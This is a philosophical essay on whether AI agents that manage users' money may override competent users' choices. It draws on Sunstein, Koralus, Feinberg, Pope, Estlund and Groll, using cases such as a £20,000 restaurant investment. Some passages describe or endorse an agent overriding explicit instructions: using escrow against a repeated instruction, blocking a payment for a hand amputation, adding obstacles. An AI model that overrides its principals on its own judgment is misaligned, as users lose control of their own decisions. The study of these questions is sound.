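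They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows everything about how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making a mistake. Joe would then have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the director to satisfy.

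In one experiment, students given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. Similarly, a user might say yes to a decision described as "back your friend's restaurant" and no to the same decision described as "give up your savings", and neither answer would be more authentic.

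Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. People who pay more than they need to for exactly the same energy are making a mistake by their own standards, and so is someone about to pay a fraudster. But an agent has no comparable standard for telling the restaurant investor how much a friendship is worth.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends attempts to correct people's preferences by appealing to structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defence doesn't assume that there is a rational person inside each of us. But someone with two conflicting preferences can usually restore consistency by giving up either one. If an agent notices that a user's answer about a payment changes with how the payment is described, it should show the user both descriptions and ask which answer they want to keep.

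### Sunstein's choice engines

AI could make these interventions far more personal. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes tools that use information about a person to recommend what to choose, and develops the idea in *Brave New World?* (2024; published in a law journal in 2025). With such a tool, someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, and receive a short list.

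A choice engine could correct errors caused by missing information or by bias, particularly present bias, which is the tendency to give the future too little weight. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. The engine could compare the total costs and rank the cars as Good, Better and Best, or mark one "Best For You", and still let the buyer see the others.

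Establishing that a particular buyer is biased is harder. In one study that Sunstein cites, car buyers acted as if $1.00 in future fuel savings, already discounted to present value, was worth only 16 to 39 cents off the purchase price. But other studies found that buyers respond closely to changes in petrol prices. Sunstein warns against asserting present bias without demonstrating it. An engine that assumed everyone was biased would wrongly correct people who simply like big cars.

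Personalisation is meant to help with such differences between people. Sunstein reports that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people who most need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample was willing to pay about $1 to avoid seeing them. A general warning can therefore annoy people who don't need it and do little for those who do. An agent that knew its user could skip the fraud warning for someone who checks every payee, and give a more detailed one to someone who has twice sent money to impostors.

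Sunstein's engines vary in how much they interfere. A moderately paternalistic engine would put obstacles, such as "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks, in the way of choices it rated as poor. A highly paternalistic one would forbid those choices or make them extremely difficult. Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom, and *Liberal AI* (2026) connects this theme with Mill.

There are three main dangers:

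- The engine may know too little about the person. If it relies on a few facts such as age and income, it will give similar advice to people with very different values.
- The AI may have biases of its own. Language models show some of the biases that people do, and may have others that nobody has identified.
- The designers may want the user's money. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it produced ten techniques, such as showing the customer even more expensive cars first.

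The third danger seems the most serious, because an engine can use the same knowledge to correct a bias or to exploit it. Suppose a bank's agent has learned that its user hates losses. It could dwell on the restaurant's risks to keep the £20,000 in one of the bank's own low-interest accounts. The user would have trouble telling this from honest concern. Sunstein calls for legal safeguards, including restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others.

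### Koralus's case for questions

Koralus thinks nudging by AI would be dangerous even if the designers meant well, because it could affect almost every decision a person makes.

One problem is that people may not want an AI agent that nudges them. A health agency can put gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, but hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures. Koralus concludes that personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user has significant control over the AI. This conclusion is a little hasty, since people do pay personal trainers to say unwelcome things, although they choose their trainers and can fire them.

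Another problem is accountability. People can argue in public about whether a warning label is a good idea because they all see the same one, but they have no shared experience to discuss if an AI nudges each of them differently. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges" would be of little use, since people would probably dismiss it without reading it, as they often do with cookie banners.

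Koralus worries most about learning. When many employers guaranteed a pension, people could sensibly accept whatever their employer provided. The rules later changed, and people who had never needed to plan were probably less able to do so. Every nudge relies on a picture of how the world works that can become outdated. If an AI filters nearly all of someone's options through such a picture, they have fewer chances to notice that it is wrong or to discover what they value.

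Koralus argues that this may happen, but he doesn't offer evidence that it has. He also cites researchers who, after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results), found no evidence that nudges work. If they are right, nudges may be less dangerous than he fears and less useful than Sunstein hopes. But an agent that adjusts its wording to one person for years is very different from a poster in a canteen, so the older results may be of little use in predicting its effects.

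Koralus proposes that AI should help people reason by asking them questions, as Socrates did. In his view, a judgement is a person's own if it would survive the questions they ought to consider, regardless of who raised them. Suppose a hurried customer on a food delivery app is about to order fish and vegetables, which they would also choose after careful thought. A banner announcing today's most popular dish makes them afraid of missing out, so they order that dish instead. The banner removed no options, but it led them to a choice they wouldn't have made on reflection. A good philosophy tutor, by contrast, makes sure that a student has considered the main questions and accepts that the student may reach a different conclusion.

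Questions can also manipulate people, as Koralus admits, and too many would make it impossible to decide anything. Even a good tutor's views influence which questions they ask. An agent that asked five questions about failed restaurants and none about the friend would be steering the user. Koralus answers that the system must itself be trying to find the truth, and that users must own and control it. Users would find it hard to check whether the system is trying to find the truth.

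Still, questions have an important advantage over nudges because the answer can correct the agent. Suppose it asks, "How will you pay the rent if the restaurant closes?" and the user replies that they own their home outright. The agent then learns that its main worry was unfounded, which it would not have learned by making "cancel" the default.

### Making people choose can be paternalistic

Sunstein argues in a 2014 paper that asking users to make every decision can be paternalistic too, even when the aim is to avoid steering them, because people sometimes choose not to choose. They may be busy, lack expertise, or want to avoid blaming themselves if things go badly. Forcing them to decide on the grounds that deciding is good for them overrides that choice.

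Suppose a user has handed their finances to an agent because they hate thinking about money. They ask it to put £20,000 somewhere sensible, and it compares eleven accounts and asks them to pick one. This is paternalistic if the agent is trying to make the user more financially responsible, but not if it can't tell whether they will need the money next year. In that case, it would be better to ask only about next year. Sunstein thinks requiring a choice may sometimes be justified, especially when people need to learn or to form their own preferences and choosing for themselves won't lead to more or worse mistakes.

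He recommends what he calls simplified active choosing, in which people choose between making the decision themselves and accepting a default. An agent could ask, "Do you want to set your own limits for large payments, or use the standard ones?" Answering takes some effort, and some people would rather not be asked. It seems worth asking once about a setting that will affect payments for years, but not before every payment.

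### Choosing a coach

Users can also ask for an AI that challenges them. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train language models largely on which of two responses people prefer at the time. This rewards agreeable answers, which don't always help in the long run. They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being.

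Users could also choose what role the AI plays. As a concierge, it does what the user asks; as a collaborator, it thinks the problem through with them; and as a coach, it challenges them. When the AI disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can always overrule it. It could move from a nudge to an open challenge and, when the stakes are high, to suggesting outside help.

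A user who selects "coach" has asked for disagreement, which gives the agent a kind of consent that a default lacks. If a developer turns on coaching for everyone, a user who leaves it on may like it or may never have looked at the settings. But selecting "coach" is only consent to hear objections. To block the user's payments, the agent would need a more specific instruction in advance, like the night-time rule on large transfers.

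Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because labels and defaults can still steer people. If a developer called the two modes "Thoughtful" and "Impulsive", for example, few users would feel free to choose the second. Users who most need a coach may also be the least likely to want one.

Training such a mode is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with users days or weeks later to measure outcomes such as whether they have fewer regrets. But the agent can influence the regret users report, just as it can influence their later thanks. Measures that don't depend on users' opinions, such as whether they can still pay their rent, would be harder to influence in this way.

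### The mild options, from best to worst

An agent that has doubts about the £20,000 can do several things short of overriding the user. Those that help the user think about the decision are better than those that depend on the user not thinking about it.

1. State a fact the user may not know before sending the money, such as that the account belongs to a private individual and not to their bank. This takes a few seconds and involves no judgement about how the user should live.
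2. Ask one open question, such as what will happen to the money if the business fails. The answer may reveal a problem with the user's plan or with the agent's objection to it. The drawback is that a user who has already thought about it may find the question patronising.
3. Give an opinion, with reasons. This is more honest than pretending to be neutral, and it is what a user who has chosen a coach would expect. Other users may give a confident AI's opinion more weight than it deserves, so the agent should say how sure it is.
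4. Set a default that the user can cancel with a word: "I've scheduled this for 9am, because people sometimes change their minds about large payments overnight. Say 'now' and I'll send it tonight." A tired user gets time to think, and a determined one loses a few seconds. But the default relies on inertia, and the agent shouldn't use it if the user has already said that the money must go tonight.
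5. Add obstacles, such as making the user type out the full amount. Like repeated requests for confirmation, these soon wear people down, and they are hardest on users who already find typing difficult.
6. Slant the wording or layout without telling the user. The only argument for this is that it might work, and the end-of-life study suggests that an open default might work just as well.

These options suit some users better than others. The fraud victim needs the fact about the account, then a question about who they think will receive the money. The sleepless user already knows the facts, so the question and the overnight default are more useful. The restaurant investor also knows the facts and has had weeks to think. The agent can give its opinion once. If the investor still wants to go ahead, repeating that opinion would only put pressure on them.

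## May a competent and informed choice ever be overridden?

The restaurant investor knows the odds, is thinking clearly, never asked the agent to stop them, and has heard the agent's opinion. If the agent still won't send the £20,000, its only remaining reason is that the investor will be better off, which makes the refusal hard paternalism.

Few philosophers think hard paternalism is always wrong or always fine. Begon observes that even strong opponents usually call paternalism only presumptively wrong, meaning that a good enough reason could outweigh the objection. Many people who resent meddling also support seat belt laws and bans on selling heroin. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the objection is and what could outweigh it. Some opponents argue that people know their own interests best, but the objections below would apply even to an agent that knew a person's interests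 better than that person did.

### A trivial interference with a large benefit

The objections differ most when the interference is tiny and the benefit is large. Suppose a user is spending the £20,000 on a camper van and tells the agent to pay the seller by bank transfer. The agent points out that an escrow service would hold the money until the van arrived, and that signing up takes a minute. The user understands this, can't be bothered with the form, and repeats the instruction. The agent uses the escrow service anyway and says so. The seller turns out to be a fraudster, and the user gets all the money back.

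Joel Feinberg would still have objected. In *Harm to Self*, he held that adults are sovereign over choices that mainly affect themselves, and that this sovereignty is all or nothing. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) quotes his remark that there is "no such thing as a 'trivial interference'" with it. Feinberg compared a small breach of sovereignty to a minor invasion of virginity. On his view, neither the lost minute nor the £20,000 affects the answer, because the payment was the user's to make.

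Kantians often reach the same verdict for a different reason. They think we must always respect other people's rational agency, and that denying an adult a decision, however mistaken, treats that person as a mere means to their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Kant's bans on lying and force already rule out the main tools of paternalism. An agent that openly refused to pay would neither lie nor use force, so a Kantian could object to the refusal only as disrespectful.

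Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because of the interferer's reason. As Begon explains, Shiffrin counts an act as paternalistic if one person substitutes their judgement for another's, on a matter that is legitimately the other's to control, because they assume their own judgement is better. Refusing to help a friend put up shelves can be paternalistic if the reason is that the friend ought to learn carpentry and won't do it unprompted. On this view, the escrow payment would presumably be just as insulting if the form took one second. But that doesn't rule it out, since having £20,000 at stake might justify the insult.

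Jonathan Quong's account is similar but narrower. He counts an act as paternalistic only if it aims at the other person's good and rests on a low opinion of their reasoning, willpower or control of their emotions. Believing that someone lacks information through no fault of their own doesn't count as a low opinion of this kind, so holding a payment only because the user couldn't have known about a fraud would not be paternalistic. When paternalism is wrong, he thinks, it is because it treats an adult as unable to pursue their own good and so gives them a lower standing than the person interfering. He calls it presumptively wrong, so again a large benefit could justify it. It is also hard to see how the judgment "you hate filling in forms" lowers anyone's standing, though the objection has more force against an agent that makes such judgments about its user every day and acts on them.

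Cholbi's argument in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) is about people, but it suggests that software could insult its users even if it has no opinions about them. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which we define by a state of mind but which people can also commit by accident or through ignorance. He judges an act by the mistrust it shows, which may differ from the mistrust the actor feels.

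Cholbi also offers a way to rank interferences. He distinguishes three powers that we use in running our lives:

- Recognition is seeing an option as worth considering at all.
- Discrimination is choosing among the options we recognise.
- Satisfaction is carrying out what we have chosen.

Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult child to drink. She could interfere with recognition by keeping the child ignorant of alcohol's appeal, for instance by eating only at restaurants that don't serve it and changing the channel during alcohol adverts. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers. Or, if the child has already decided to abstain, she could interfere with satisfaction by concealing that a hard-drinking friend has called. Cholbi thinks interfering with recognition needs the strongest justification and interfering with satisfaction the weakest.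 Someone who controls which options we notice also shapes every choice we make afterwards, and shows more distrust of us than someone who interferes later.

The escrow payment interferes only with satisfaction, because the user wants both the van and protection from theft but has chosen a poor way to pay. For Cholbi, a large benefit could therefore justify it. The same benefit might not justify lying to the user about the seller, or filtering out camper vans so that they never thought of buying one. Cholbi accepts the odd consequence that tying someone to a chair to keep them from a dessert is less objectionable, as paternalism, than misleading them about how it tastes, although it may well be worse overall. By the same reasoning, refusing to fund the restaurant is milder paternalism than exaggerating its chances of failure. The ranking holds only when the goal is the same, so stopping someone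 from reaching their church could be worse than misleading them about pasta.

Cholbi argues that it is wrong to distrust even someone whose reasoning really is poor, because respect means honouring the boundary between one person and another. It also means presuming that others have adequate reasons for their goals, even though they sometimes won't. This is a good argument for a presumption, but it doesn't establish how large a benefit must be to override it.

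### The case for overriding

The basic argument for paternalism, as given in Arneson's 1998 encyclopedia entry on the subject, is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The objections above are reasons not to, so the argument is incomplete as stated, but two philosophers have developed it further.

Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are often irrational in predictable ways and so fail to get what they want. Many smokers, for example, would like a long and healthy life. Conly would use compulsion, including bans, to help people reach their own goals, but not to replace those goals with better ones. She would probably not object to the escrow payment. Her argument gives an agent much less reason to stop the restaurant investor, who wants to help a friend and has found a way to do it. And as with Sunstein's car buyers, a particular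 user may not be making an error that is common among others.

Richard Arneson argues from welfare that people's lives go better if a small restriction spares them a disaster. In *Paternalism, Utility, and Fairness* (1989), he adds that a ban on paternalism favors good choosers, who keep their freedom and lose little because they would have chosen well anyway. Most of the harm falls on poor choosers, who are often worse off to begin with, through no fault of their own. It may be fairer to accept a restriction that mildly annoys good choosers and rescues poor ones. Begon notes that Arneson himself once defended a complete ban on paternalism.

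The fairness argument is good but awkward to act on. An agent could make every user go through escrow, which inconveniences competent people for the sake of others. Or it could identify the users who choose poorly and restrict only them, which is the demotion Quong objects to.

Arneson also objects to how much soft paternalists rely on the line between choices that are voluntary enough and those that fall just short. Two users could be almost equally tired and impulsive, yet an agent might be allowed to save only the slightly more impaired one from ruin. Arneson suggests that we may also have duties to ourselves, such as not wasting the opportunity life provides, so nobody should give up something vital for a frivolous reason. Others find it contradictory to let people destroy their power to run their own lives out of respect for that power.

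### Feinberg's concession

In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), published two years after *Harm to Self*, Feinberg conceded that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for interfering with them, though rarely if ever a strong enough one. He now thought that giving it no weight was too extreme to be plausible. He called his old position bold liberalism and his new one cautious liberalism, and described the new one as the position to which "we must retreat".

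Pope takes this as a conversion from an absolute rule to balancing, which may overstate the change. Feinberg called the concession trivial, with no obvious implications for any practical question. He compared sovereignty and a person's own good to a human being and a mouse. People weigh more than mice, but an especially fat mouse could outweigh an especially small premature baby. The concession still matters, because Feinberg had denied that sovereignty could be weighed at all. In the van case, the person's own good might outweigh sovereignty, since almost no sovereignty is at stake.

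### Pope's seven conditions

Thaddeus Pope's dissertation gives one of the most detailed accounts of when a person's good can outweigh their choice. He argues that hard paternalism is justified if and only if seven conditions hold, whether the one interfering is a state, a doctor or a spouse.

1. **Strong evidence.** The interferer has strong evidence that the other six conditions hold. Unclear cases count as unjustified. Pope is strict about this partly because people have so often used protection as a pretext, as when American courts kept women out of the legal profession on account of their supposed timidity and delicacy.
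2. **Significant harm.** The aim is to protect the person from significant harm, and not merely to benefit them. Harm is significant if it pushes either a basic interest, such as health or minimal financial security, or one of the person's central projects below a tolerable level. If a basic interest conflicts with a central project, the project wins.
3. **A low or irrational autonomy interest.** The conduct matters little to the person, or it matters a great deal but for irrational reasons.
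4. **No morally preferable alternative.** Persuasion, incentives or soft paternalism would not do the job.
5. **Likely success.** The interference will very probably work. Laws against possessing clean syringes failed this test, because they didn't stop people injecting drugs and they encouraged the sharing of needles.
6. **Net benefit.** The interference prevents more harm than it causes. A park ranger may not shoot a rafter to keep them off dangerous rapids.
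7. **Least restriction.** The interferer takes away no more liberty, and does no more harm, than the aim requires. A helmet law is better than a ban on motorcycles.

Pope accepts that these conditions would justify a state ban on cigarettes for smokers' own good, since smoking does grave harm and, he thinks, matters little to smokers. He admits that most people disagree, but he keeps the theory. An AI agent that did a user's weekly shopping on the same principle might leave cigarettes off the list, although it would fail the fifth condition if the user could easily buy them nearby.

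### Which choices matter enough?

The third condition is the contested one. Pope supports it by sorting cases according to how serious the harm is and how much the choice matters to the person.

| | The choice matters little to the person | The choice matters a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Justified, as with compulsory seat belts | Unjustified if the choice has a rational basis, as with parachuting off buildings; sometimes justified if it has none |
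| **Minor harm** | Unjustified, as with a proposed ban on splitting one's tongue | Unjustified, as with a ban on religious tattoos |

Pope does not rule out all interference with choices that matter a great deal, because of a case from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A psychiatric patient has plucked out an eye and cut off a hand for religious reasons. We are to suppose that he is sane and sincere. He asks his psychiatrist a question whose true answer would lead him to maim himself again. Beauchamp and Childress think the psychiatrist may lie, even though nothing matters more to this patient than obeying his God.

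But Pope also thinks doctors must not give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it. Maria Duran, who needed a liver transplant, had stated in writing that she would not accept blood under any circumstances, and a Pennsylvania court upheld her right to refuse. Pope distinguishes the cases because her belief has biblical and long-established support, while the other patient took a figure of speech in the Gospels literally. Pope would also let people parachute off buildings, because we can see that they are trading safety for a thrill, even if we wouldn't make that trade. Pope compares someone who overrides a choice to a judge, who may set aside a jury's verdict only if no rational jury could have reached it.

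This seems the weakest part of the theory. It protects a believer who belongs to a large church better than one who worked out a strange religion alone, and it requires the interferer to decide what scripture means. Another of Pope's examples suggests a better idea of irrationality. Mary is healthy and wants to undergo a dangerous experiment to help cure cancer, but a study of one volunteer would produce no useful findings, so her plan fails by her own standard. But Mary has made a mistake of fact. Someone should explain it to her, and if she then withdraws, hard paternalism is unnecessary.

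Pope judges what matters to a stranger by presuming normal preferences. Most motorcyclists dislike helmets only because they are uncomfortable, so a law may treat the restriction as trivial, even though a few people ride for the feel of the wind in their hair. The philosopher C. L. Ten objects that when we call a restriction trivial, we may be judging other people's activities by our own values. Lawmakers can reply that laws have to be general. An AI agent can't give that reply, because it is dealing with one user and can ask what matters to them.

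### A user who understands the gamble

The restaurant investment fails Pope's test, most clearly on the third condition. Backing a friend matters a great deal to this user, and it is perfectly understandable to prefer that to having more money.

The other conditions do little to justify a refusal. Losing most of one's savings could be a significant harm, but if the friendship is one of the user's central projects, Pope's own rule puts it ahead of financial security. There are alternatives, such as suggesting that the user invest half the money or make it a loan. A refusal won't succeed if the user can send the money through a banking app. It could do more harm than good if it ended the friendship, or if the restaurant would have survived. Refusing outright also restricts the user more than holding back part of the sum. Even strong evidence about how often restaurants close is only a small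 part of what the agent needs to know.

In another of Pope's cases, a friend has saved for years to make his family secure and is about to spend everything on a faddish gadget from a television infomercial. He knows what he is doing. Pope thinks we may stop him, because the loss would be catastrophic and the purpose is trivial. Many readers will agree, but partly because the loss would also harm his family. If he had no family, the case for protecting him from himself would be less obvious.

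It also depends on what he would say if someone asked him. Suppose a user who wants the gadget tells the agent, "I've been careful for forty years and I want to do one stupid thing before I die." The purchase is then no longer a whim, and an agent that relied on his normal preferences would have misclassified it in Pope's table. The agent would have discovered the mistake only if it asked and the user was willing to explain.

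### A hand for a bet

Suppose the user instead tells the agent to send the £20,000 to a clinic abroad that will remove their healthy left hand. The user has bet a friend £50 that they will go through with it. Two psychiatrists have found the user competent, the user knows the loss is permanent, and nobody is pressuring them. A strict soft paternalist would have to allow the payment.

Under Pope's test the agent may refuse:

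- The user has stated the plan, and the booking confirms it.
- Losing a hand is a grave harm.
- A £50 bet is a slight reason for wanting to lose one.
- The agent has already tried argument, a week's delay and an offer to arrange payment of the £50.
- The clinic accepts money only from this account, so a refusal will very probably work.
- It costs the user £50 and some pride.
- The agent blocks this one payment and leaves the rest of the user's money alone.

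The override seems right both intuitively and under the test. The overridden choice is a better example than most of one that is voluntary but still not worth respecting, given what would be lost.

The case is much harder if there is no bet and the user has felt since childhood that the hand is not part of their body, which psychiatrists call body integrity dysphoria. The harm is the same, but the choice now matters enormously to the user. It is unclear whether the choice is irrational, since some people will see only a delusion and others a person who wants relief from lifelong distress. Under Pope's first condition, overriding the user is unjustified in unclear cases, so his test would seem to forbid the agent from blocking the payment for the user's own good, which is an uncomfortable result.

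Suicide is a far more common form of irreversible self-harm, and the facts are seldom as clear. When an agent reads that its user means to die tonight, it usually can't tell a settled decision from a crisis that will pass. The fourth condition then matters most, because soft paternalism is available. Since the agent doesn't know that the choice is voluntary, it should refuse to help, keep talking, and urge the user to contact emergency services or someone they trust. Pope counts a ban on physician-assisted suicide as unjustified, but a doctor asked to assist can examine the patient in person and over time, which an AI reading messages can't do.

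### What an agent can find out

In the bet, the psychiatrists and the clinic's payment rules supplied facts that an agent would rarely have. Its ordinary position is worse.

| Condition | What an agent can usually establish | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Significant harm | The sum at risk, and whether anyone can recover it | Whether the user has other money or a family who would help |
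| Low or irrational autonomy interest | What the user says about their reasons | How much the choice really matters, or whether a strange reason is an irrational one |
| No preferable alternative | Whether it has explained, advised and offered a delay | Whether a friend could have persuaded the user |
| Likely success | Whether it can block its own payment | Whether the user will pay some other way |
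| Net benefit | Fees, deadlines and other direct costs | What would have happened otherwise, and what the refusal will do to the user's relationships |
| Least restriction | Which of its own options is mildest | Which of them this user would resent most |

An agent does best on the fourth and seventh conditions, which mostly concern its own conduct, and worst on the third, which requires it to judge what a choice means to someone else. Because Pope requires strong evidence for every condition, weakness on the third is enough to block most overrides. Confidence also falls when several conditions must all hold. If an agent were 90% sure of each of the six conditions, and they were independent, it could be only about 53% sure that all six held. To be 90% sure of all six, it would need to be about 98% sure of each.

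A developer writing a rule for everyone may have better evidence. Pope argues that we should judge a law by its effect on all the people it governs, in reply to the objection to seat belt laws that a belt has only a tiny chance of helping any particular driver. By the same reasoning, a developer with good data on fraud might justify sending large purchases through escrow, even though most sellers are honest. But this works only where the burden is small for nearly everyone, and statistics about restaurants can't show that backing a friend is unimportant to the people who do it.

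### Where an absolutist rejects the test

Someone who still holds Feinberg's earlier view could accept most of Pope's conditions as limits on soft paternalism. An agent that stops a confused user should also have evidence, choose the mildest effective means and avoid doing more harm than good. But this absolutist denies that meeting the conditions could ever justify overruling a competent and informed adult. The second and sixth conditions weigh the person's good in deciding whether to overrule them, and the absolutist rejects any such weighing. The third makes a person's authority over a choice depend on how much it matters to them, whereas the absolutist thinks a sovereign person may decide even trivial matters, and may decide them badly.

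An absolutist therefore has to say that an agent may not block the payment to the clinic to save the user's hand, even when the user's only reason for losing it is a £50 bet. This is hard to believe, and implications like it led Feinberg to retreat. It is a little easier to accept because the absolutist doesn't require anyone to help. A surgeon who refuses because they won't cut off a healthy hand is not being paternalistic. A developer could decline to let its agent pay for the operation on the same ground, though neither could justify refusing by appeal to the user's own good.

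## Does knowing better give an AI the right to decide?

Suppose the agent has the friend's accounts, the records of thousands of similar businesses and ten years of the user's messages. It correctly predicts that the user will lose the £20,000 on the restaurant and wish they had kept it.

Two common reasons for letting users decide for themselves are that people usually know their own interests best and that the decision is theirs. If an AI knows better than the user, that undermines only the first reason. An accountant may know what a client should do with an inheritance, but that doesn't entitle the accountant to do it.

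### The best-judge argument

Mill relied heavily on the claim that people know more about their own good than outsiders do. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Brave New Nudge* quotes the main passage from *On Liberty*, in which Mill argues that each of us is the person most interested in our own well-being and has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders, he argues, must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true but misapplied.

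This was a good argument against a Victorian magistrate who had never met the person in front of him, but it is weaker against an AI that has read someone's bank statements for a decade and remembers better than they do how they felt after lending money to their brother.

Even so, the agent's records contain only what the user typed, said or paid for, and people never write down most of what they care about. Some of the knowledge may not exist yet. The Cosmos Institute takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people produce much of their knowledge by acting, living with the results and adjusting. The user may find out how much the friendship matters to them only by deciding whether to risk £20,000 on it.

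Better AI could narrow these gaps, though. If the case for the user's freedom depended entirely on what the agent doesn't know, that case would weaken as AI improved.

### Sunstein and the Cosmos Institute

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein treats Mill and Hayek as defenders of free choice who emphasised what choosers know. He thinks his choice engines respect that freedom because people can ignore their advice. He also appeals to autonomy and dignity, and insists on a high degree of freedom because consumers care about different things. That last reason is also about knowledge. A regulator has to leave car buyers alone partly because it can't tell which of them prefer speed to fuel economy. An engine that could tell would have less reason to leave them alone.

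The Cosmos Institute bases its reply on Sunstein's own remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". It takes the music to be Mill's claim that we exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when we choose, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendation may get a better car, but they haven't weighed the options themselves. After ten years of this, they would still have every option but might no longer be good at judging between them.

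The essay adds that the process reinforces itself. The better the engine does, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice the user gets. A person who has deferred for years will also find it hard to notice when the engine starts serving somebody else.

Its best evidence is a study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. That is a real harm, but the study concerns schoolwork and doesn't show that people who take advice about cars forget how to judge what they want.

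A deeper problem with the muscle argument is that an agent could simply count practice in choosing among the benefits of leaving people alone. Suppose the restaurant investor is 91 and has a few months to live. More practice would do them little good, so by this argument an override would do them almost no harm. Yet their claim to decide seems as strong as a 30-year-old's. The Cosmos Institute comes closer to explaining this when it describes autonomy as people setting the standards by which they judge their options. But it mostly defends autonomy by describing how badly people turn out without it, which is again a claim about what is good for them.

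Sunstein wants users to be able to reject the advice, and the Cosmos Institute thinks this isn't enough. Neither is defending an agent that blocks payments. We need an argument about authority to explain why a better-informed agent has no right to decide for the user.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that whoever knows best should be in charge. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But he denies that this alone gives those people authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid things by command. He writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor, whose expertise hardly anyone disputes, gets the right to operate on us mainly from our consent.

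*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) uses a religious example to illustrate the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from knowing best. If knowing best were enough, we could settle whether Catholics may rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism is true, and Catholics who already held power would need to convince only themselves. The essay was part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists should have more say over policy, and the same objection applies to economists. An agent that controls a user's bank account is like the Catholics in power, because it can act as soon as it has convinced itself.

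Estlund proposes that expertise can justify political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. He adds in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question is not rhetorical, because some bosses are legitimate. Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

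Caplan has a point about majorities, but it doesn't apply to the restaurant investor, who isn't outvoting anyone. The investor could claim the right to decide because these are their savings and they will live on what is left, while the agent could claim it only because it knows more.

Estlund thinks knowledge has some bearing on authority. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty, and a coin flip would not bind him in the same way. But a jailer who knows the jury got it wrong may not open the cell on his own authority. Good judgement can be a reason to give someone a power, but it does not give them that power by itself.

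### Weighing a user's wishes and obeying them

An agent could do what a user says and still treat the decision as its own. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) describes Bob, a competent stroke patient who refuses a feeding tube because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. In one version, Bob's doctor weighs his refusal along with everything else that affects his good. She concludes that his refusal is enough to make surgery the worse option, and tells him she has decided against it because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for but is annoyed: "It was not your decision to make!"

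In Groll's terms, the doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive, which means she weighed it along with other considerations and it made the difference. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that once he refused surgery, she should have decided whether to operate without considering whether it would be good for him.

This applies only to people who can make the decision. Carl needs the same tube and refuses it too, but he is confused and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. His refusal doesn't settle the matter, but whoever decides for him should still weigh it, because the harm of forcing surgery on him could outweigh the benefit of the tube.

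Groll also explains why knowing better does so little to weaken a competent person's authority. Someone's assertion gives us no reason to believe a claim we know is false, but an instruction can give us a reason to follow it even when we know that doing so will do no good. A user who says "send the money" is giving the agent an instruction, not evidence about what is wise, so the agent can't defeat it with better evidence.

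The difference could matter a good deal to a developer. Suppose an agent scores each action by its expected benefit to the user and subtracts a penalty for disobeying. With a large enough penalty, it would nearly always send the money, and a tester might conclude that it respected its users. But it would be reasoning like Bob's doctor. It would override the user whenever the expected benefit exceeded the penalty, and probably more often as its predictions improved.

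On Groll's view, Bob can refuse surgery but can't necessarily demand it, because the doctor may have reasons of her own. He can demand only that she not turn him down purely for his own good. In another of Groll's cases, Eleanor bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' sake, though they all object. Groll thinks this is wrong but that the same ban would be fine if she were cutting costs, which is a strange result. By that reasoning, an AI company could acceptably impose a £10,000 transfer limit to save money, but not to protect its users. Companies would then have a reason to describe their protective rules as commercial ones.

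Groll leaves open why an agent may not step in when it is justified in believing that a competent user will choose badly. Groll calls this a hard question and says that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry thinks we have a right to control how others use our good, much as we control how they use our bodies or our property. That right would explain why an AI needs the user's permission even to provide a real benefit, though it may only restate the idea that the decision is the user's. Van Oosterum groups Groll, Parry and David Enoch together because all three treat paternalistic reasons as excluded rather than outweighed.

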